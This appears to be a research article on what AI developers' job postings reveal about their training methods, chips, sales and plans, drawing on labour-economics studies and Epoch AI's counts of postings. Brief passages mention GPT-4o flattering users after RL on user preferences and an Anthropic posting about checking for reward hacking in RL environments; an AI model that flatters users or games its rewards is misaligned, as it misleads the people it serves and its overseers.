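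The MIT team accounted for nearly 7,000-fold of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of about 3 for data and everything else. A forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, explains why that factor is probably too low. The team measured how well models predicted text, but developers choose data largely to improve performance on useful tasks.

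DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher fits either view. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, another forum comment, notes that Gopher matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, and that its paper describes no obvious algorithm that would explain this. A reply said that DeepMind had trained Gopher on about 20 times as much book text as was used for the open families. If the books explain the result, DeepMind's advantage came from owning a large library, which a rival can't get by hiring DeepMind's researchers.

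### What money can't yet buy

A developer can plan and pay for much of the data work. Building replicas, hiring experts and mining code for tasks are routine, though hard to do well at scale. Filtering text is becoming routine too, since a team can train small models on different selections of text and keep the best selection. The post on pre-training cites Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks AI researchers could run such tests automatically.

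Research matters most where no program can check the answer and a model has to grade the work against a rubric. Money helps with writing the rubrics. OpenAI, for example, got more than 260 physicians to write them for a set of medical questions. But money doesn't ensure that the rewards are right. Patel and AJ attribute GPT-4o's flattery of users partly to RL on user preferences, which rewarded behavior that users liked but OpenAI didn't want.

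The graders are also unreliable. In Rajan's audit, an AI judge was wrong about half the time when it declared that a new test would block a particular wrong fix. Rajan could catch these errors by running the tests, but nobody can do that for an essay or a business plan. *Learning Design Taste through Verifiable Synthetic Environments and Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that addresses the problem for web pages. It uses five layers of checks and withdraws an environment if the AI judge's scores drift from a separate measure. Human experts still have to calibrate the system.

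Another open question is how far generated text can replace new human writing in pre-training. Filtering can only select from existing text, so its gains will eventually run out. The experiment on Patel's website didn't test generated text, and the researchers list this question among those they most want answered.

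## Research on how much job postings reveal about employers in general

Companies need people to build replicas, write tasks and check graders, and they usually find at least some of them through public job postings. Good candidates and rivals both want to know what the work involves.

In July 2020, a Twitter job posting for an engineer revealed that a new team, codenamed Gryphon, was building a subscription platform. News sites reported on the posting, and Twitter's shares rose by more than 8 per cent. Within a couple of hours, Twitter had removed the mention of subscriptions. It later restored the original text, probably because the plan was already public.

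*Disclosing Labor Demand* (Sran, 2025) uses this case to introduce a trade-off that every employer faces. Detailed job postings attract applicants. According to industry figures that Sran cites, about 3 per cent of people who click on a posting of under 1,000 characters apply, compared with 12 to 15 per cent for postings of about 5,000 characters. Some of that difference may exist because more attractive employers write longer postings. But detail can also reveal confidential information. In 2016 Nvidia revealed an unreleased graphics card in a posting for a marketing manager, and then deleted the posting. Another company lost trade secret protection for its client list because it had named clients in its job postings.

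Managers and personnel departments write most job postings without involving investor relations staff, which may be why postings sometimes reveal information by mistake. Some firms sell analyses of postings by their clients' competitors.

### A law that made secrecy more valuable

Sran studied just under 3 million postings by more than 6,000 American manufacturers from 2014 to 2017 to find out whether employers deliberately withhold information. Sran measured specificity by the number of words in a posting, comparing only postings for the same kind of job with the same number of specialised skills and the same degree and experience requirements. If two companies each want a mechanical engineer with five specialised skills, a degree and experience, the longer posting probably includes more detail about what the engineer will do and why the company needs one.

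Companies with more to hide disclosed less in their job postings. Privately held manufacturers' postings for innovative jobs were about 3 per cent shorter than those of similar listed companies. Listed companies that had more often obtained permission to redact their financial filings also wrote shorter postings. In industries that rely heavily on trade secrets, the share of postings without the employer's name was about 4 percentage points higher, a large difference given that only 5 per cent of all postings for innovative jobs were anonymous.

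These companies may differ in other ways, so Sran also looked at a change in the law. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of May 2016 let companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. This gave manufacturers a reason to invest more in secret technology, and so to hire more skilled people. They also had a reason to write less about that technology, because the law protects only information its owner has kept secret.

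The law took effect across the whole country at once, so Sran couldn't compare states with and without it. The study instead compares innovative jobs, such as engineers, computer scientists and managers, with jobs in sales and production, where a posting is less likely to give away new technology. In simplified form, the regression is

$$\ln W_i = \beta\,(\text{After}_i \times \text{Innovative}_i) + \text{controls}_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

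where $W_i$ is the number of words in posting $i$. The product in brackets is 1 for innovative jobs posted from May 2016 onwards and 0 for all other postings. The coefficient $\beta$ is therefore the change in innovative postings beyond the change in the others. The controls cover the job's requirements, its location, the industry and the month.

The 2023 working version of Sran's paper gives these results:

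| Measure | Change in innovative postings relative to others |
|---|---|
| Number of specialised skills | +6% |
| Words, with the same requirements | −2.7% |
| Words, in places where the job is quickest to fill | −3.0% |
| Words, in places where the job is slowest to fill | −1.1% |

Employers asked for more skills but explained the jobs less. Their explanations shrank least where workers were scarce, and there the change was too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the trade-off, since a vague posting does more harm when good applicants are hard to find. But the evidence on scarcity is only suggestive, because a gap this large between the places where workers were most and least scarce would turn up by chance about 8 per cent of the time even if scarcity made no difference.

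The average innovative posting had 554 words and about 11 specialised skills, so the changes come to roughly 15 fewer words and less than one extra skill. Sran could detect changes this small across millions of postings, but nobody could detect them in a single posting, so a vague posting is very poor evidence that a company is hiding something.

Managers may also have written less because they didn't yet know what their new projects would need, but the estimate barely changed when Sran controlled for business uncertainty. A harder problem is that innovative postings had already become somewhat shorter relative to the others between 2014 and 2015, before the law. The drop in mid-2016 was sharp, but some of the overall change might have happened without the law.

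### Why competition can make postings more specific

Cao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Technological peer pressure and skill specificity of job postings*, found that companies under intense technological competition gave more specific skill requirements for technical jobs. If secrecy were all that mattered, these companies should have written the vaguest postings.

The researchers scored how precisely each posting described the required skills. *In Silicon Valley, human capital trumps intellectual capital*, an article from Cao's own university, George Mason, illustrates the scoring with machine learning. A request for someone to build machine learning tools would score low. One for someone to use Python and decision trees to assess credit card risk would score higher, and one that named a particular kind of decision-tree algorithm and the exact prediction task would score higher still.

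On average, companies facing intense competition disclosed 27 additional specific skills. This figure probably covers all of a company's postings in a year, because the researchers combined the postings' scores by company and year, and a typical innovative posting in Sran's data lists only about 11 specialised skills. The effect also appeared for senior jobs such as marketing director, but not for cleaners or kitchen staff.

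The two studies conflict less than they seem to, mainly because they measure different things. Cao and colleagues measured the skills listed in postings, while Sran held the number of skills fixed and measured how much other text there was. A company can name every programming tool an engineer must know without mentioning what the engineer will build. In Sran's data, innovative postings listed more skills after 2016 but contained less explanation.

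The studies also look at different pressures. Strong competition makes hiring good people more urgent, while the 2016 law made secrecy more valuable. Sran chose manufacturers because they tend to rely on trade secrets, and Cao and colleagues found that competition had less effect on companies that do.

Competition had a stronger effect on incremental innovators, whose patents mostly build on earlier work, than on companies that pursue new directions. The researchers speculate that companies working on breakthroughs have too much to lose. If a company is making a slightly better version of a familiar product, its rivals can already guess most of what they would learn from a job posting.

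The kind of competition may also matter. *Matchmaking or Information Leakage?*, a study of over 8 million job postings by listed companies, found that competition in the product market limits how specific postings are. It also found that companies with more specific postings had more productive employees and lower staff turnover. This fits the idea that detail helps employers find the right people, but well-run companies may just write more detailed postings.

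### What the number of postings predicts

Outsiders can also learn about a company from how many jobs it posts. Gutierrez, Lourie and colleagues (2019), in *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, found that a company's performance tends to improve after its number of postings rises. The link was stronger when the company seemed to be expanding than when it was replacing people who had left.

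Maxey (2020), in *Savvy Investors Look to Job Postings to Predict a Company's Performance*, describes a study of job postings on the websites of 2,255 listed American companies from August 2007 to December 2016. Increases in postings were associated with later growth in staff, spending, revenue and earnings. Share prices also tended to rise around the time postings increased, even after the researchers excluded days with earnings announcements and controlled for news coverage. Investors therefore seemed to learn something new from the postings, though mostly from 2012 onwards, when more firms were collecting and selling the data.

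Lev and Wu (2022), in *Identifying Overvalued Stocks with Corporate Job Postings*, reached a similar conclusion with a different database. They divided each company's new postings in a year by its total assets, and found that this rate predicted sales growth for at least three years. Sales in their sample grew by an average of 11.3 per cent a year, while a company whose posting rate was one standard deviation higher could expect growth of about 13.8 per cent in the following year. The rate predicted sales growth better for companies that hire mostly skilled people.

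These are averages over thousands of companies, with many exceptions. For example, a researcher on the 2,255-company study told Maxey that an overconfident chief executive may hire too many people. A company that doubles its postings is probably expanding, but the total doesn't show what it is building.

### Postings that nobody fills

Some postings don't lead to a hire because the employer had no plans to fill the job soon. These "ghost jobs" seem to be common, but estimates of how common depend heavily on the definition.

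Hindustan Times' *‘Ghost Job’ Ads Are Getting So Bad* reports that, according to the hiring platform Greenhouse, about 19 per cent of its clients' postings in the second quarter of 2026 were ghost jobs. Greenhouse counted a posting as a ghost job if it received at least one application but led to no interviews, tests or other hiring activity.

Ng (2024), in *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, estimated that up to 21 per cent of job postings were ghost jobs, with higher rates in specialised industries and larger companies. Ng collected about 269,000 reviews of job interviews from the website Glassdoor, used ChatGPT to label whether some of them showed signs of a ghost job, and trained a smaller model on those labels to classify the rest. One suspicious review described an interviewer who asked nothing about the applicant's abilities, which could indicate either a job that didn't exist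 or a bad interviewer.

The two figures cover almost entirely different postings, so neither confirms the other. Greenhouse counted postings that led to no interviews, while every review in Ng's data came from someone who had been through a hiring process. If each figure is accurate for its own group, the total share could be well above 20 per cent. Economist Alicia Modestino gives a range of 20 to 25 per cent in Boston 25 News' *Applying but never hearing back?*, published in December 2026.

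Comparing official monthly figures for job openings and hires can't show what share of advertised positions result in a hire. Openings are counted on the last business day of the month, while hires are counted throughout it, so an employer could fill many of the April openings in May. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Arizona senator warns ‘ghost jobs’ are warping labor data*, nevertheless compares 7.6 million American job openings in April 2026 with 5.1 million hires and concludes that roughly one in three advertised positions didn't result in a hire.

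The Congressional Research Service's *“Ghost” Job Postings* (2025) points out that no official count of ghost jobs exists and that most companies publishing estimates sell hiring services. Many postings also go unfilled for innocent reasons. A recruiter quoted by SHRM, an association for personnel managers, suspects that a main one is that employers forget to take down outdated postings. In October 2026, Entrepreneur's *This Major Red Flag* reported that 43 per cent of American technology postings on the job site Indeed were over 30 days old, but real jobs for specialists can easily take that long to fill.

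Ghost jobs distort the number of postings more than the text. A company that advertises for chip designers just to build a list of candidates still reveals that it expects to need chip designers. The count is too high, but growth rates are still right if the ghost share stays constant. If a fifth of postings are always ghost jobs, a rise from 100 postings to 200 means a rise from 80 real jobs to 160, so both double. If the ghost share instead rises from 10 to 30 per cent, real jobs go from 90 to 140, an increase of only 56 per cent.

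A bill in New York would make these postings easier to interpret. Employers with at least 100 staff would have to state whether they intend to fill a job within 90 days, intend to fill it later, or are only collecting résumés. The National Law Review's *Governor Hochul Re-Elected* (2026) reported in November that the legislature had passed the bill but the governor hadn't yet acted on it.

### How much one posting proves

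An outsider usually learns much more from finding a job posting than from failing to find one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a company has a certain secret project. If the project exists, there is a 50 per cent chance that a visible posting points to it. If it doesn't exist, there is still a 2 per cent chance of a posting that seems to point to it, perhaps because the company wants the same skills for something else. Out of 1,000 such cases, the outsider should expect:

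| | Posting seen | No posting seen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project exists | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| No project | 16 | 784 | 800 |
| Chance that the project exists | 86% | 11% | 20% |

Written as a formula, the chance after seeing a posting is

$$P(\text{project}\mid\text{posting}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.100}{0.116} \approx 0.86,$$

and the chance after seeing none is

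$$P(\text{project}\mid\text{no posting}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.98} = \frac{0.100}{0.884} \approx 0.11.$$

A job posting is 25 times as likely if the project exists as if it doesn't. A lack of postings is only about twice as likely if the project doesn't exist as if it does, because half of real projects have no posting. So a lack of postings can easily mislead, as it did with Anthropic's chip programme.

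The result depends on how well the company keeps its projects secret. If only 10 per cent of real projects led to a visible posting, finding none would lower the estimate only from 20 to 19 per cent. Finding one would raise it to only 56 per cent, because false alarms would make up nearly half of the postings seen. If 95 per cent of real projects led to a posting, finding none would lower the estimate to about 1 per cent.

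False alarms matter just as much. A posting for a "hardware engineer" could fit many projects. If the chance of a false alarm were 10 per cent instead of 2, a posting would again raise the estimate to only 56 per cent. A posting that gives a project's codename and purpose, as Twitter's did, is much less likely to be a false alarm.

An outsider who finds two such postings can apply the factor of 25 twice, which would raise the estimate to over 99 per cent, only if the postings are independent. If both come from the same team and the outsider has misunderstood what that team does, the second posting adds almost no evidence.

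### Applying this to AI developers

AI developers compete hard for a small number of experienced people, so they probably have to avoid very vague postings. The results on scarce workers and on technological competition both suggest this. But trade secret law gives developers the same reason it gives manufacturers to leave out what the new employee will work on. Their postings should therefore reveal more about skills and tools than about projects.

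Job postings should also reveal more about routine work than about new inventions, if the difference between incremental and breakthrough innovators holds for teams within a company. A developer hiring engineers to speed up model serving on a particular chip risks little by naming the chip. Describing an unpublished training method is much riskier, and the developer can wait until the interview to explain it.

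A developer may not need to advertise, because it can move its own staff onto a secret project or approach a rival's researchers directly, as xAI accused OpenAI of doing. Sran could study anonymous postings but couldn't observe all discreet hiring, and the other studies also rely on public postings. Missing unadvertised hiring is a bigger problem when studying small research teams than when studying data work or model serving, where a company may need to hire too many people to rely on personal contacts.

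The findings on posting counts are harder to apply to AI developers. Counts predicted performance best when companies were hiring to expand, which is mostly why fast-growing developers hire. But the findings are averages across thousands of companies, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so one unusual company could make a pattern appear or disappear. Outsiders also already know that these developers are growing. They would rather know which teams are growing, and whether a burst of postings for one team predicts what the developer will release. The studies tested whether counts predicted sales, profits and staff numbers, not products.

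## What counts of AI developers' job postings found

Epoch AI has studied AI developers' job postings twice. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) sorted the jobs that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were advertising in early March 2026. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) did much the same in June for DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba.

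Both articles mix inferences from one detailed posting, from the share of postings for a kind of work, and from finding no postings at all. These three kinds of inference aren't equally reliable.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind

The biggest change in the March data was in sales. Over the previous year, sales-related jobs had risen from 17 to 31 per cent of openings at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI, becoming the largest category at both companies. Technical jobs helping customers use AI accounted for much of this growth, with their share rising six percentage points at each company. Research made up only 12 per cent of openings at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

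Denain and Hutcheson also counted jobs for particular projects. A dash means that they give no figure.

| Openings in March 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding products (Codex, Claude Code) | 10 | 5 | — | — |
| Custom chips | 21 | 0 | — | — |
| Consumer devices | 15 | — | 2 | — |
| Robotics | 7 | — | 9 | — |
| Human data (people who label data or teach the model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |

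The counts include no total for RL environments, but Anthropic advertised several jobs building them, in two separate teams. OpenAI was hiring for a team that works on RL with simulators and generated feedback. Anthropic was also hiring people to oversee data centres that outside companies design and build, and had three openings for lawyers to negotiate the contracts.

### Reading the shares

A smaller share of openings doesn't have to mean fewer jobs. Jobs outside sales fell from 83 to 69 per cent of Anthropic's openings, but their number still rose if total openings grew by more than a fifth over the year ($83/69 \approx 1.20$). At OpenAI, the total had to grow by more than about 14 per cent. Both companies were growing fast, so both were probably advertising more jobs outside sales than before.

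The job-search company TrueUp (2026) counted 647 openings at OpenAI and 432 at Anthropic in April. Applying Epoch AI's percentages to these totals gives about 45 research openings at OpenAI and 52 at Anthropic. OpenAI's research share was lower than Anthropic's mainly because OpenAI was advertising many more jobs of other kinds.

It isn't clear what counts as a research job, either. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) cites Anthropic's careers page, where the company says that its engineers do lots of research and its researchers do lots of engineering. Dunham reports that AI developers are replacing specific job titles with "member of technical staff" (*AI labs are giving everyone the same title. Does seniority still matter?*, 2026). Many people hired as engineers will therefore work on training, and the 12 and 7 per cent figures probably leave some of them out.

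Other counts give different figures for the share of openings in sales. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, an undated newsletter article, used Claude Code to sort the openings at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. It put sales, including marketing and partnerships, at about 40 per cent for both Anthropic and OpenAI. An anonymous website, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, gave 29 per cent for OpenAI in May 2026, and its figures for Anthropic work out at about 30 per cent. That is close to Epoch AI's result, though the site doesn't explain its sorting rules. The year-on-year rise that Epoch AI found is probably more reliable than the exact share in any of these counts.

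Counting jobs by title can badly distort comparisons between companies. The newsletter found 25 openings at OpenAI for forward deployed engineers, who build AI systems for particular customers, and concluded that OpenAI had 12.5 times as many as Anthropic. Epoch AI's broader category covers everyone who helps customers adopt AI, including solutions architects and "AI success engineers". Combining Epoch AI's shares with TrueUp's totals gives about 110 such openings at OpenAI and 48 at Anthropic, a ratio of 2.3. The counts come from different months, but much of the discrepancy is probably because the companies use different titles for these jobs.

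DeepMind's percentages are the hardest to compare with other developers'. The newsletter put research at 36 per cent of DeepMind's openings and the anonymous site put it at 39 per cent, several times OpenAI's share. But Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini, so DeepMind hardly needs salespeople of its own, which makes research a larger share of its openings.

### What a single posting can give away

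OpenAI has said little about its consumer device, but its job postings describe much of it. One engineer would build imaging systems for a portable, battery-powered product. Another would get Transformer models to run on the device itself, and a third posting mentions custom silicon (chips designed for the purpose). Two jobs in Singapore suggested that manufacturing was getting closer. Denain and Hutcheson infer from the postings that the device will be portable, have a camera, and run AI on its own chip.

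The camera is well supported, because a company would not hire camera engineers for a product without one. The custom chip is less certain, because the phrase about custom silicon in OpenAI's *Operating Systems Engineer* comes from a general description of the team. The same sentence appears word for word in OpenAI's *Camera Software Engineer, Consumer Devices*, so the second posting adds no evidence. According to the camera posting, the team also works with "silicon vendors", so at least some of the chips may come from other companies.

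Some of the Chinese postings are just as revealing about chips. ByteDance wanted an engineer to speed up its main system for serving language models, using Nvidia's programming software CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, a program made for Nvidia's chips. Wu and colleagues call this a smoking gun, and the posting is hard to explain unless ByteDance serves its models on Nvidia chips. Another ByteDance posting gives priority to applicants who know the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon. That is weaker evidence, since a company may want people with this experience before it has decided to use the chips widely.

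Z.ai said in a posting that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator with 16 billion weights, entirely on Chinese chips. Wu and colleagues estimate that Chinese developers' largest models are 10 to 100 times bigger. Their best guess is that Chinese developers often use domestic chips to serve models but rarely to pre-train large ones. The postings don't show whether this is right, because they list the chips but not how many each company has or how it divides the work among them.

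Wu and colleagues also found signs that start-ups were building data centres. MiniMax wanted someone to help build its own, and Moonshot AI wanted someone to coordinate rented cloud computing with centres it was building itself. DeepSeek was advertising a data-centre job in Inner Mongolia. According to Ma's *DeepSeek, Other Chinese Tech Firms Show Signs of Expanding Into AI Infrastructure*, by August the company was looking for specialists in electrical engineering, heating and ventilation, energy and civil engineering. A company that hires civil engineers is almost certainly planning to build something, whereas an operations job could mean looking after rented machines. By August, *DeepSeek Plans 1GW Data Center in Inner Mongolia, China* (Oladimeji, 2026) had also relayed a Bloomberg report of such a plan.

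Postings for people who teach models can show which skills a developer is working on. In March xAI was recruiting bankers, traders and credit analysts to train Grok, its chatbot. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Hiring Credit Experts, Bankers to Teach Grok Finance* (2026) reports that the subjects included leveraged loans, distressed investing and mortgage-backed securities. A rival could tell that xAI wanted Grok to get better at professional finance, but would still have to write its own tasks.

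### Sales, cities and experience in China

Most of Z.ai's sales-related postings were for selling to businesses, including state-owned ones, while MiniMax and Moonshot AI were mostly hiring for marketing. Outsiders can check this split between business and consumer sales against company accounts, which are better evidence than postings, and the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai fit the pattern. About 70 per cent of MiniMax's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from products for individual consumers, such as a companion app. Z.ai got 73.7 per cent of its 2025 revenue from running models on its customers' own computers.

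The check is encouraging, but it covers only two companies, and the answer was already available in their accounts. Wu and colleagues had good reasons to leave the other three out of the comparison. ByteDance and Alibaba may handle sales in other parts of their corporate groups, and DeepSeek had only one sales posting among 47.

DeepSeek contributed 47 of the 1,604 postings, less than 3 per cent, so readers can learn almost nothing about DeepSeek from averages for the whole sample.

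Among the Chinese developers' postings that gave a location, 63 per cent listed Beijing, and 93 per cent listed at least one of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. About 85 per cent of the postings at the four Western developers were in San Francisco. Engineers in the same city can easily change jobs and hear each other's gossip, so know-how may spread somewhat more slowly between Chinese developers, whose jobs are less concentrated in one city. Nobody seems to have tested this, and Beijing alone probably has enough engineers for a lot of know-how to spread through gossip.

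The average minimum work experience was 5.5 years in American technical postings and 1.6 years in Chinese ones. But the Chinese average includes many postings that give no number, which the researchers counted as zero. Among postings that give a number, the Chinese average is 3.4 years and the American one is still 5.5, which shrinks the gap from 3.9 years to 2.1.

The article is inconsistent about which postings count as zero. According to one note, every posting without a stated requirement does, but according to another, only campus recruitment postings do, and the average leaves out any others without a stated requirement. Either way, more than half of the Chinese postings behind the 1.6 average must have counted as zero, because $1.6/3.4 \approx 0.47$. Campus postings make up nearly 20 per cent of the Chinese companies' engineering openings, so some of these jobs really do require no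 experience. For jobs aimed at experienced people, 3.4 is the better figure.

Even the smaller gap is relevant to the spread of know-how. If Chinese developers do hire many people straight from university, those hires can't bring much from rival developers and have to learn from published work and their new colleagues. But the postings would miss most researchers hired directly from competitors.

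### When there are no postings

Denain and Hutcheson found no postings for chip jobs at Anthropic, which they said wasn't developing its own chips. The lack of postings is only weak evidence of that, because a developer can staff a small project without advertising.

OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind also had no openings for people who label data, but Denain and Hutcheson point out that all three use such people on a large scale, mostly through outside companies or less visible hiring. Outsiders can tell that the missing postings reflect how the work is organised only because they know from other sources that it gets done. Without that knowledge, they might have concluded that only xAI pays humans to teach its models.

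Wu and colleagues also looked for signs that Chinese developers rent computing power abroad, which would be a way around American export controls. They found none and drew no conclusion from this, which is sensible because a company with a legally sensitive arrangement has good reason to keep it out of a job posting.

Counts of job postings sometimes miss jobs that were advertised. The newsletter says that only DeepMind, of the three companies it covered, had hardware and chip jobs. Yet the same article predicts a consumer device from OpenAI because OpenAI was hiring camera and connectivity engineers. The newsletter probably counted those jobs in another category. It also says that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring, but FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a page on a small job-tracking site, lists an opening for an alignment researcher that was two years old in August 2026. If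 that posting was up the whole time, the newsletter missed it.

### Anthropic's jobs on weapons and misuse

In July 2026 Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 openings at Anthropic for people to stop misuse of its models, in areas ranging from nuclear weapons to financial scams. One was for an "Enforcement Analyst focused on Radiological & Nuclear Harms". An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the titles name the exact harm on purpose, to attract the right candidates. Naming these harms also reveals little, since Anthropic's chief executive has been warning about them publicly for years.

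Several commentators interpreted these jobs as a forecast of AI threats. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, wrote that the adverts "read like a threat assessment". An opinion column in The Western Journal, *Anthropic's Job Openings Reveal the AI Threats Coming Next*, cited a job managing intelligence on weapons threats that pays up to $455,000, and argued that companies don't offer such salaries to prepare for imaginary dangers.

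The salary is weak evidence of alarm, because Anthropic offers up to $850,000 to engineers who build RL environments. The jobs aren't unique to Anthropic either, since Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026) mentions a similar one at OpenAI.

The anonymous website had explained much the same hiring differently two months earlier. It grouped together Anthropic's 91 safety, legal and compliance jobs and said the company needed them to sell to large companies and governments. Both explanations could be partly right. The postings show that Anthropic was spending money on preventing misuse, but they can't show whether it was more worried about terrorists or about losing customers. Nor do they show how much its models could help someone build a weapon.

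### Openings and hires

A team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or it might not exist yet. Denain and Hutcheson point out that a single posting for a research engineer could lead to one hire, ten or none.

OpenAI's plans for 2026 show roughly how much the number of openings can differ from the number of hires. The Financial Times reported in March that OpenAI meant to grow from 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Financial Express' *Amid Anthropic rivalry, OpenAI to go against layoff boom*. That would take about 3,500 hires even if nobody left, over five times the number of openings TrueUp counted in April. OpenAI must have planned to hire several people through many of its postings, or to keep replacing filled postings with new ones.

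xAI's 27 human-data openings were an even poorer guide to the size of its team. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported in June that the team included hundreds of experts. Some of the openings may not have led to a hire at all, because xAI had just paused its hiring of specialists to train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Pauses Hiring for Specialists to Train Grok Chatbot* (2026). By August xAI's *Human Data Manager* (2026) was advertising for that kind of work again. A count in March, June or August would have given a different impression of the same strategy.

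Some postings stay up for years. FirstIn found 749 openings at OpenAI on 21 August 2026. The oldest, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, and one for acquiring training data had been open for 2.9 years. FirstIn suggests that such jobs have very high standards or unattractive pay, or that nobody accepts them. It seems at least as likely that OpenAI keeps a single posting up to hire many people, in which case the oldest postings may be for the work it needs most steadily.

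A count of open jobs on a given day therefore mixes decisions from 2023 with decisions from last week. New postings are a better sign of a change in direction, and Lev and Wu used them in their study of sales growth for listed companies. A burst of new postings is even easier to interpret. In March, DeepSeek published 17 postings, including ones for an agent infrastructure engineer and an expert in evaluating data for agents. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek’s Latest Job Postings Highlight Pivot to Agentic AI* (2026) took them as a move towards AI agents. But a burst shows when a company decided to hire, and the research may have started much earlier.

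### How much of this is about training

Most of the findings concern products, sales and buildings. The postings closest to training methods are for people who build RL environments, and some describe the work surprisingly openly.

Anthropic's job posting for *Research Engineer, Environment Scaling* describes someone who picks valuable tasks, designs the rewards, manages outside data suppliers and develops checks for reward hacking. This matches what Barber and Denain's interviewees said about suppliers and quality control. The match is useful because the posting comes from a developer that wasn't trying to sell environments. The job pays $350,000 to $850,000, so Anthropic evidently doesn't consider managing suppliers and checking data routine office work.

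Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Universes* advertises a job on a team that trains models on long tasks in "ultra-realistic settings", where the model has to cope with interruptions and ambiguity. Anthropic's *Staff Machine Learning Engineer, Virtual Collaborator* says that models need training on real organisational data and workflows to do a lot of office work. This could help a rival decide what data to collect, since real company data is harder to get than invented spreadsheets. But neither posting explains how a grader scores a long, ambiguous task, which is what other developers would most like to know.

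OpenAI's postings are vaguer. *Researcher, Synthetic RL* mentions self-play (a model practising against itself) and simulators, and says the team wants to go beyond "the current prevailing methodology". It doesn't say what that methodology is or whether any alternative has worked. *Research Engineer, Frontier Evals & Environments* says the team builds data, environments, graders and training methods, which would be true of almost any post-training team. *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* (recursive self-improvement) does reveal its team's aim, which is to build AI systems that will eventually do OpenAI's research themselves. It says the team designs evaluations and trains models in the abilities they lack, but gives no details.

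None of these postings is as detailed as the table in *DeepSeek-V3.2* that gives the number of tasks of each kind, and none includes a learning rate or a formula. The ByteDance posting about serving is more specific than any of them because it names the software an engineer would use. This fits the research on other employers, which suggested that postings would reveal more about routine work than about new inventions.

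Job postings can show outsiders which problems a developer considers unsolved. Anthropic's posting for a *Full-Stack Software Engineer, Reinforcement Learning* lists four goals for the company's whole RL organisation. Two are "solving the science of long-horizon tasks and continual learning" (learning that continues after a model's initial training) and "scaling RL data and environments to be comprehensive and diverse". The other two are automating software engineering and training the production model. The posting describes long tasks and continual learning as a scientific problem and the collection of training data as a matter of scale, though recruiters may have chosen these words without much thought.

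## Whether the job postings predicted what the developers did

Enough time has passed since Epoch AI's two counts to compare some readings of the job postings with what the developers later did. Even when a reading is right, the posting is useful to an outsider only if it reveals something earlier or in more detail than the press does.

### Anthropic's chips

On 24 March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson published their view that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, wasn't developing its own chips.

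Reuters' *Anthropic weighs building its own AI chips, sources say* (10 April 2026) reported that Anthropic was exploring whether to build its own chips. One source said the company hadn't chosen a design or formed a dedicated team, and others said it might still decide only to buy chips.

If those sources were right, the March reading was narrowly correct, because Anthropic had no chip team to hire for. But the contrast it drew between the two companies' strategies lasted only 17 days. A few executives can discuss a project like this for months without advertising a job. They had good reason to take their time, since designing an advanced chip costs roughly half a billion dollars.

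Searching the postings for chip-related words could have led to the opposite mistake, that of taking other work for chip development. In early 2026 Anthropic was advertising for an *Engineering Manager, Accelerator Platform*, whose team turns "raw silicon" from suppliers such as Google and Amazon into a platform that the rest of the company can use.

More signs appeared over the summer, again not in job postings. In June Anthropic hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* treats the hire as a sign that Anthropic was moving from exploring the idea of a chip to developing one. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* then reported that early work had begun and that Samsung might make the chip. Constantin (2026) covered that report on 2 July in *Anthropic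 is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*.

Anthropic's job posting *Research Engineer, Chip Design RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026) appeared about 11 days later, dated 13 July on a job board. According to SiliconANGLE's *Confirming rumors, Anthropic reveals plan to develop custom chip* (2026), the company wanted to build simulations in which Claude could learn to test new chip designs. It was especially interested in formal methods, which check a design under every combination of operating conditions.

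This posting is ambiguous on its own, because Anthropic might have wanted Claude to get better at chip design so that it could sell Claude to chip companies. Only a reader who had also seen the press reports had a good reason to connect the job with an Anthropic chip.

The order of events is also partly uncertain because the dates may be wrong. Job boards copy postings from company websites, sometimes late, so the original may be older than 13 July. SiliconANGLE and TechRepublic's *Anthropic Is Hiring Engineers to Build Its Own AI Chips* (2026) both wrongly put the Samsung report in June. An error of a few weeks could change whether this posting came before or after the Samsung report, but it would still have come after the April report.

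On 5 August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip team, and reporters found a listing for silicon engineers. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Confirms It Is Building An In-House Chip Team For Claude* (2026) calls this the company's first official acknowledgement. Wang (2026), in *Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*, notes that the press had reported the plan since April. Someone who relied on Anthropic's careers page would therefore have learned of the plan three to four months later than a Reuters reader.

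### What the chip listing added

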